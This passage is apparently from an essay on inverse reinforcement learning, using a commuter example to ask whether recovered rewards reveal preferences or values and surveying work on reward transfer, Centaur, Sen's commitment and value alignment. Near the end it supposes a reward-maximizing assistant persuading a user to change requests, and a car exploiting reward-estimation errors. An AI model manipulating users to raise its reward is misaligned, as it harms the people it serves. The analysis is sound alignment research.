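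An agent whose body changes may no longer be able to make the movements it copied, but a reward for reaching a place still applies. To find such a reward, Fu and colleagues fitted two functions at once, one representing the reward and the other a potential that absorbs the effects of the old dynamics. Their proof that this works assumes that the outcome of each action is certain and that the reward depends only on states. If the reward can also depend on actions, amounts can shift between the two functions, just as the commuter's 1.386 can move between the park and the turn.

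The experiment is strong evidence that a recovered reward can do something a copied policy can't, but it is weaker evidence about people. The demonstrator was a simulation trained on a reward its designers had chosen, so there was a reward to recover. The score measured how well the damaged ant moved, and no demonstrator with two disabled legs was available for comparison. An agent can perform well without behaving like a person. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 study by Remonda and colleagues in which agents rewarded for fast laps drove as fast as people but controlled the car in fundamentally different ways.

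In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) treat reward transfer as a statistical problem. They study an expert observed in one environment and a learner who must act in another, where actions may have different effects or the discount factor may differ. The obvious method is to estimate the expert's reward, then treat that estimate as known and compute a good policy for the new environment. Any error in the estimated reward carries over into the policy calculation.

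Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. They prove that this removes the first-order effect of errors in how well the fitted values satisfy the expert's equations, so an error of 0.1 would matter on the scale of roughly 0.01. Limited data on where actions lead still causes errors. The proof requires the expert's data to cover the situations that the learner will reach. Experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

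With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer, and both assume what would have to be shown before the recovered reward could be read as a person's preferences. Hao and colleagues assume that the expert follows the softmax rule, that the same reward applies in both environments, and that the analyst has chosen the right normalization. If the analyst wrongly sets the value of driving through the park to zero, solving the equations together only estimates the wrong reward more precisely.

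*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) shows that pooling records from several people can build accidental patterns into the reward. Suppose most drivers in a data set like to pass a certain bakery on their way to work. The pooled reward may treat the bakery as part of getting to work, and a learner could then take a detour to pass it after the roads change. The paper's method looks for rewards that relate to expert behavior in the same way for every demonstrator. In simulations with altered dynamics, agents trained on these rewards performed better.

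This result makes it harder to treat good transfer as evidence of a person's preferences. Ovinnikov and colleagues attribute differences between experts to individual preferences, and their method improves transfer by filtering those differences out, leaving the task that the experts share. An analyst who wanted to know what one driver likes would be more interested in the differences that were removed, such as the driver's liking for the bakery.

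### Forecasting an experiment

In a randomized experiment, the people who receive a treatment differ from the others only by chance. An economist can therefore fit a model to the untreated group, forecast how the treated group will behave, and compare the forecast with what happened. Todd and Wolpin (2023), reviewing research that combines experiments with models of choice, trace this design to a 1985 study by Wise. The study used a housing experiment in which some low-income families, chosen at random, received a rent subsidy. Wise fitted a model of housing demand to the families without the subsidy and used it to forecast the program's impact.

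Todd and Wolpin's 2006 study examined a program in rural Mexico that paid families whose children attended school. Their model described how parents decide each year whether to have another child and which children to send to school. They fitted it without any data on how families behaved under the program, then compared its forecasts with the results of the experiment. The forecast effects on school attendance were close to the measured ones. Rawat and Rust cite this as a case where a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment changed behavior.

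Children who go to school give up a wage, and wages differed between children, so the data showed how parents respond to the cost of schooling. The model could therefore forecast the response to a payment that lowers this cost, even though no family in its data had received one. Similarly, an analyst who had learned from fuel prices or parking fees how much a dollar matters to the commuter could forecast the effect of the commuter's first toll.

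This forecast is much harder to get right than one about next month's mornings, and a correct one is stronger evidence of preferences. But a method without a reward function could also make it. Suppose a family has an income of 400 pesos and a child who could earn 100. If the program pays 30 for attendance, the family has 430 with the child in school and 500 with the child at work. A family with no program, an income of 430 and a child who could earn 70 faces the same two amounts. An economist could therefore forecast the first family's decision by looking up what families like the second one do. This assumes that families respond the same way to a peso from the program as to a peso of wages, but it doesn't assume that they maximize anything. Showing that the full model is needed would require forecasts that are more accurate than the lookup table's, or that cover something the table can't,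 such as how parents plan ahead for younger children.

Rawat and Rust put a second study in the same category. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) adapted the two-function method from the ant experiment to readers of serialized fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. They set the reward for quitting to zero, which separates the pleasure of the current episode from the anticipation of later ones. The abstract describes 15 months of data on reading and payments, and counterfactual analyses which found, for example, that free access can lead the same reader to buy more later, but it mentions no experiment. A counterfactual analysis computes what the model implies about a new policy, and someone has to try the policy to find out whether the model is right.

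A separate study by Lee, Kumar and Sudhir may provide a suitable test. They examined a natural experiment on a fiction platform that shortened the wait for free episodes by different amounts, across 10,000 series and more than a million users. Shorter waits increased reading. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic ones could reduce paid reading. Predicting both effects, and the size of cut at which the first gives way to the second, would be a demanding test of a reward fitted only to behavior before the change.

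### A forecaster with no reward in it

Success in new situations would be stronger evidence for preferences if models without a reward function could not achieve it, but a model called Centaur can. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They further trained a large language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Given a description of an experiment and the choices so far, Centaur produces a probability for each possible next choice, without anyone fitting a reward function to the participant.

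Binz and colleagues scored the forecasts by log loss, the same measure as in the minimax theorem. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialized psychological models did in all but one of the experiments they compared. It also predicted people's choices well when they changed a task's cover story, altered its structure or moved to a new kind of problem. These changes test the forecasts in new states, and some of them alter what the available actions do.

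Binz and colleagues presented such a model, Centaur, as a first step toward a unified theory of cognition, but other researchers objected. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. A model can therefore predict human choices closely in one set of tasks without sharing the limits that shape those choices. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with a command to always choose a particular option. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often kept giving the answers that participants had given under the original instructions. This suggests that it relied partly on statistical cues in the transcripts rather than on the instructions.

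These failures give defenders of recovered rewards some support. Centaur needed millions of choices, and an economist can't learn from its forecasts who gains from a lower car tax. It may also contain something like a reward in its billions of parameters. But the same objections apply to reward models, because a fitted reward can also pick up accidental cues, such as a bakery or a mislabeled gate, and a good score on familiar tasks won't reveal them.

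Centaur can also be useful without being called a theory. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that it predicted well and a simpler model predicted badly, then used those choices to improve the simpler model. An IRL researcher could do the same. If a reward-free forecaster predicts drivers' behavior much better than the recovered reward does, the reward is missing something systematic.

### The rivals a good test has to beat

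A forecast's success is evidence for one explanation over another only when the two make different predictions. On the old road layout, "the commuter likes the park" and "the commuter turns out of habit" both predict a turn on 80% of mornings, so no number of ordinary mornings can favor either. After the city reroutes the turn to bypass the park, the first predicts 50% and the second still predicts 80%. If the commuter then turns on 10 of the next 20 mornings, that result is about 87 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second.

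Animal psychologists use a similar test for habits. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training then pressed less in a test where pressing produced no food. Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing. The two groups had behaved alike while the food was good, so the experimenters could tell only after the change which rats' pressing still depended on the food's value.

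A forecast that is more accurate than one based on habit is not enough to show a preference, because a commuter who finds the new junction confusing might also turn half the time. A better test would use a prediction that other explanations are less likely to match. Suppose the commuter moves to a town where one of two roads passes through two parks like the old one. If the parks' rewards can be added together, that road has a reward of 2.77 and the commuter should take it on 94% of mornings. Neither confusion nor a habit formed at another fork would explain that figure. An analyst with records of other people choosing between such roads might still reach it by imitation, so the test should use a situation that those records do not cover.

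If a recovered reward passed several such tests, and did better on them than habit, imitation and lookup tables, it would support the conclusion that the commuter has a stable disposition to respond to parks, detours and tolls in a certain way. The reward would also describe that disposition more accurately than its rivals. On Guala's account of preferences as dispositions, having such a disposition amounts to having a preference. The minimax theorem cannot establish this, since it holds equally for a commuter whose recovered reward fails every test.

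Even accurate forecasts under changed conditions would not rule out every rival explanation. A model of someone who seeks low reward, with the opposite reward function, makes the same forecasts in every environment, so only an assumption about how people choose can exclude it. Correct forecasts about tolls and new roads also don't show why a commuter favors a route. Someone whose doctor has prescribed half an hour among trees might accept the same detours and pay the same tolls as someone who enjoys the view. Their choices would differ once the prescription ended, but a traffic study is unlikely to test that change.

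## Whether a recovered preference is a value

Suppose the recovered reward has passed every test an analyst can set: the evidence identifies it, the commuter chooses by the softmax rule, and the forecasts stay accurate on new roads and under new tolls. On most accounts the commuter then prefers the park trip, but it doesn't follow that the commuter values the park.

The commuter may take the park road to avoid a dangerous junction on the direct road. A city that interpreted the weight of 1.386 as a love of parks might build a second park along the same road. If the rewards of parks add up, the city would expect the value of each morning to rise from 1.61 to 2.83, but this commuter would gain nothing. Repairing the junction would raise the value of a morning by 0.47. It would also cut the commuter's use of the park road from 80% to 50%, so a city that judged its work by park traffic would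 consider the repair a failure.

A better feature list could prevent this mistake. If the analyst had recorded danger and watched the commuter at other bad junctions, the weight would have gone to safety. The problem is harder when the features are right but people act against their own preferences or have preferences they don't endorse.

### Acting from commitment

The economist Amartya Sen made the classic case that people's choices can differ from their interests. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected to defining preferences by choices, because under that definition anyone who chooses consistently is maximizing their own utility, whether they are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist".

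In a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen distinguished two ways of acting for others. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. Your concern is commitment if the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to help stop it. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

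Suppose the direct road passes a school. One commuter turns into the park because seeing children wait in traffic is upsetting, so the detour makes the morning more pleasant. Another isn't upset by the children and would enjoy the faster direct road, but thinks it wrong to add to the traffic there. Both turn off on 80% of mornings, so both get a weight of 1.386, although only the first is better off for turning.

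The weight is a fairly good guide to what the committed commuter values, but a bad guide to what they enjoy. The reverse is true for the commuter who stops at the betting shop each morning and regrets it each evening. Sen complained that economists expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize their idea of what should be done and describe their actual choices. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his remark that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Of the four things Sen lists, MCE IRL fits its weights only to the person's actual choices.

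Sen suggested adding rankings of rankings. The betting commuter acts on a ranking that puts stopping at the shop above driving past, but would rather have the opposite ranking. The morning choices show only the ranking the commuter acts on.

Commitment can also take the form of a rule. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. A reward function can imitate a rule with a penalty. If driving past the school carried a penalty of 5 and the roads were otherwise equal, a softmax commuter would avoid the school by odds of 148 to 1. But a bonus of 5 for taking the road past the school would cancel the penalty, while a person who keeps the rule on principle might not break it for any bonus.

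### Preferences that people do not endorse

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a broader objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks options, without giving a reason for the ranking. Values, in their sense, are "thick" concepts such as beauty, humor and health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. People construct their preferences from these values, so an analyst who knows only the preferences will struggle to extend them to new options in ways the person would endorse.

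Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. A commuter choosing between roads evaluates the safety, beauty and speed of each road separately, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides. Using a weighted sum of features assumes that the weighing always succeeds. In their example, someone choosing between life in a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equally good.

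A softmax model can't represent a person's inability to compare two options. If the person is as likely to go as to stay, the model gives the two options equal rewards. It then predicts that adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward for one of them would raise its probability from 50% to 62%. But someone who can't compare freedom with security may be just as torn after the bonus as before.

Preferences also adapt to what is available, a point that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A commuter who has never had a safe cycle path may come to like driving. The preference is real, and forecasts based on it may be excellent, but a helper who treated it as the commuter's considered view would have no reason to suggest a cycle path. Addictive environments can shape preferences too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that asking what people would want if they were better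 informed is a partial solution, but point out that adaptation need not leave a person any better informed than before, so the test may not show which preferences should count.

They also concede that a single reward function can be adequate in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. The commuter's choice of road is normally a decision of this kind. The objection is stronger when someone uses weights fitted to road choices to decide where the commuter should live, or whether the city should license more betting shops.

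### Why choices may still be the best evidence

A defender of recovered rewards can question whether better evidence exists, since what people say about their values is unreliable too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's reports about an experience can vary with when they are asked, and that on some psychological theories the reasons people give justify their actions without causing them. Saying that health matters most also takes no effort, whereas acting on it by walking to work takes an hour.

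People may not know their own tastes until they have acted on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a viewer who tries a range of film genres before deciding they enjoy thrillers most. If asked at the start, this viewer would have given a sincere but uninformed answer.

In reply to an earlier version of this defense, Sen argued that we can learn about preference and welfare from sources other than choice, and that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations. Both points are right, but neither shows that the other sources are more accurate than choice.

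The defender can improve the case by giving more weight to considered choices. Suppose that one Sunday evening the betting commuter signs a form barring them from the shop. Signing is also a choice, and it is evidence of the ranking the commuter endorses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor models like this, which assume that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, and which give more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer.

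Suppose the analyst is unsure whether the commuter ranks stopping at the shop one unit above driving past or one unit below. Let β, the inverse of the softmax temperature, measure how closely a choice follows the commuter's considered judgment. Each choice then shifts the odds between the two rankings by a factor of exp(β). If the commuter acts on impulse in the mornings, with β equal to zero, 200 visits to the shop leave the odds unchanged, while a single Sunday decision not to stop, with β equal to 2, shifts them by a factor of 7.4 against the shop.

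The conclusion depends on the analyst treating the morning bets as impulsive and the form signed on Sunday as considered. A friend who thought the commuter signed the form in a passing fit of guilt would swap the two values of β and reach the opposite conclusion. Which choice to treat as considered is a normative assumption that the analyst can't infer from the choices themselves. Still, statements and considered choices tend to be wrong in different ways, so if a commuter condemns the betting in conversation and also signs the form, the two together are better evidence than either alone.

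### Learning human values by watching people

These distinctions matter most when someone builds a machine to act on the recovered reward. Stuart Russell has long argued that machines should learn their objectives from people, because an engineer who writes an objective by hand can easily leave out something important. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described this task as a cooperative game in which a person and a machine both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn before it acts.

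Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* turned this into three principles. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell used "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about in how the future goes, so the committed commuter's concern about the school counts as one. But the machine must still use behavior to distinguish commitments from cravings.

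Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target, even when a machine has learned them correctly. They propose that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. On their account, a good assistant doesn't claim certainty about what a person wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and may put a person's values ahead of an immediate request. If such an assistant knew about the Sunday form, it would not direct the commuter past the betting shop, even if the recovered reward favored that route. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise calls for "thick models of value" in its subtitle.

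They argue that developers already do something similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of outputs and the developer fits a reward to their answers. Raters usually judge outputs by a standard, such as whether they are helpful, harmless or true, and these judgments needn't match what the raters would like for themselves.

This proposal changes the role of IRL but still requires it, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences to help. Someone also has to state what good assistance is, so the problem that stated values are unreliable arises again when people agree on the standards.

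### What current methods recover

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from a list of named values. Experts compare examples by how well they serve each value, and the method fits a separate reward function to each one. It then uses a form of maximum-entropy IRL to infer how much weight a particular agent gives each value.

The paper illustrates the idea with two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the highway, because its total is −5.4 and the city route's is −5.6. The paper warns that such results depend on the units. If the analyst measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve, the totals would become −4.8 for the highway and −4.6 for the city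 route, and the same weights would favor the city route. So the claim that efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability has no fixed meaning until the analyst chooses the units.

The tests used simulated agents with known weights. In one, firefighters balanced professionalism against saving lives at any cost, and the method recovered their weights almost exactly. In the other, drivers crossed a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, with weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency:

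| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights programmed into one driver | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weights the method recovered | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

The recovered weights reproduced this driver's routes with no error and ranked 95% of random pairs of routes correctly. But they put 15% of the total weight on sustainability, which the driver does not care about at all. Fast roads in the network also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. This error occurred even though the experimenters gave the algorithm the agents' exact policies, while a real analyst would have only a limited record of behavior.

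The paper also assumes that agents act mainly on their values, never prefer to work against one, and agree on what each value means, so the simulated agents' choices reflect their values by design. The tests show that the method can often recover the weights of such agents, but they can't show that a real driver's routes express the driver's values. The paper's main aim for future work is to find suitable real-world data.

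*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models' replies. In one scenario, someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The language model is told the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies. The analysis assumes a softmax choice over a weighted sum of three goals: giving accurate information, being kind, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. Psychologists had already used this model of choice to explain why people call a terrible cake "not amazing".

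Murthy and colleagues tested the fitted weights on held-out responses. The mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights. When they told the language models to be informative, kind or both, the weights moved in the expected directions, and by more than they do when people receive similar instructions.

The second check is more informative because the experimenters knew what they had changed. It also gives a reason to read the weights as a speaker's goals in a particular task rather than as their values. Telling a person to be blunt for the next ten minutes would change their goal and shift the fitted weights, but it wouldn't change their values.

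### Forecasting with a reward and maximizing it

A forecaster's score depends on the situations the demonstrator encounters. A system that maximizes the estimated reward instead chooses situations where that estimate is highest, so an error in the estimate that never affects a forecast can determine what the system does.

Even at the fork, maximizing the recovered reward gives up the guarantee of doing as well as the commuter. A car that copies the commuter's 80% rate keeps that guarantee, whatever a park trip is really worth. A car that maximizes the recovered reward takes the park road every morning, which is worse than the commuter's result if the trip's true reward is negative. If that reward is positive but the commuter has hidden reasons for taking the direct road, the car does not account for them and loses 0.22 per morning.

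The losses can be much larger when the car has options that the commuter never had. Suppose the park road takes 10 minutes, and the analyst replaces the yes-or-no feature with m, the number of minutes in the park. The weight becomes 0.139 per minute. Another reward fits the record equally well, 0.277m − 0.0139m², which describes someone who likes the park but has had enough after 10 minutes:

| Minutes in the park | Reward if every minute counts equally | Reward if the commuter tires of it |
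|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 2.77 | 0 |
| 60 | 8.32 | −33.3 |

Both rewards lead to the same forecast, that the commuter takes the park turn on 80% of mornings, and to the same worst-case loss. But a car that maximized the first would circle the park until it ran out of fuel. If the analyst had listed circling among the commuter's options, the commuter never choosing it would have counted against the first reward. The danger comes from options that the analyst left out or that only the machine has.

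Errors that cancel out on average can also mislead a maximizer. Suppose a car compares 1,000 untried routes, all actually worth zero, using estimates with independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 3.2, and the car will take that route even though it is worth no more than the others. With a million routes, the highest estimate would be about 4.9, so searching more routes widens the gap between the chosen route's estimated and actual value.

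A system that maximizes reward may also gain by changing the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose reward depends on the user's current instruction and adds up over time. If the assistant receives a reward of 2 for fulfilling a request for the direct road and 1 for fulfilling a request for the park, it gets more reward by persuading the commuter to ask for the direct road instead of the park. A forecast can't change the commuter in this way if nobody acts on it.

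### Remedies and the gaps they close

One remedy is to keep a distribution over rewards instead of a single best estimate. Suppose the car gives each reward in the table a probability of one half. The average reward is then highest at 15 minutes in the park, so the car doesn't circle. A more cautious car, which maximizes the lower of the two rewards, stays for 10 minutes, as the commuter does. Keeping a distribution makes unfamiliar situations less dangerous, provided that the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. It does little for the betting commuter, because every reward fitted to the mornings is higher for stopping at the shop.

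Questions and corrections provide new evidence. The car could ask whether the commuter would enjoy 20 minutes in the park, where the two rewards differ by 2.77. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in the best case, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen examples can determine a reward with p features. The reward in the last column of the table has two features, m and m², so comparing trips of 0, 10 and 20 minutes would be enough. The proof requires error-free answers about how much better one trip is than another, which few people could give. Corrections are easier to give, since the commuter only has to take the wheel when the drive becomes tedious. But they come after the mistake, so they suit mistakes that someone can undo.

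Asking people questions can also reveal that they don't endorse a preference. At eight in the morning the betting commuter might ask for the shop, and at eight in the evening might ask the car to avoid it. The car has evidence of both rankings, but the answers don't determine which one it should follow. The answers are also behavior, so interpreting them requires an assumption about how people put what they want into words.

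Someone therefore has to state the normative assumptions. The car's designers might write that the commuter's morning choices govern the choice of road, while decisions made the evening before govern betting. They would then be moving from preference to value by deciding which judgments count. That decision is not evidence of whether the commuter likes the park or fears the junction, or of how an hour of circling would feel, so the designers would still need the other two remedies. But the commuter can read and reject a written rule, which is much harder when the same assumption is hidden in a list of features.
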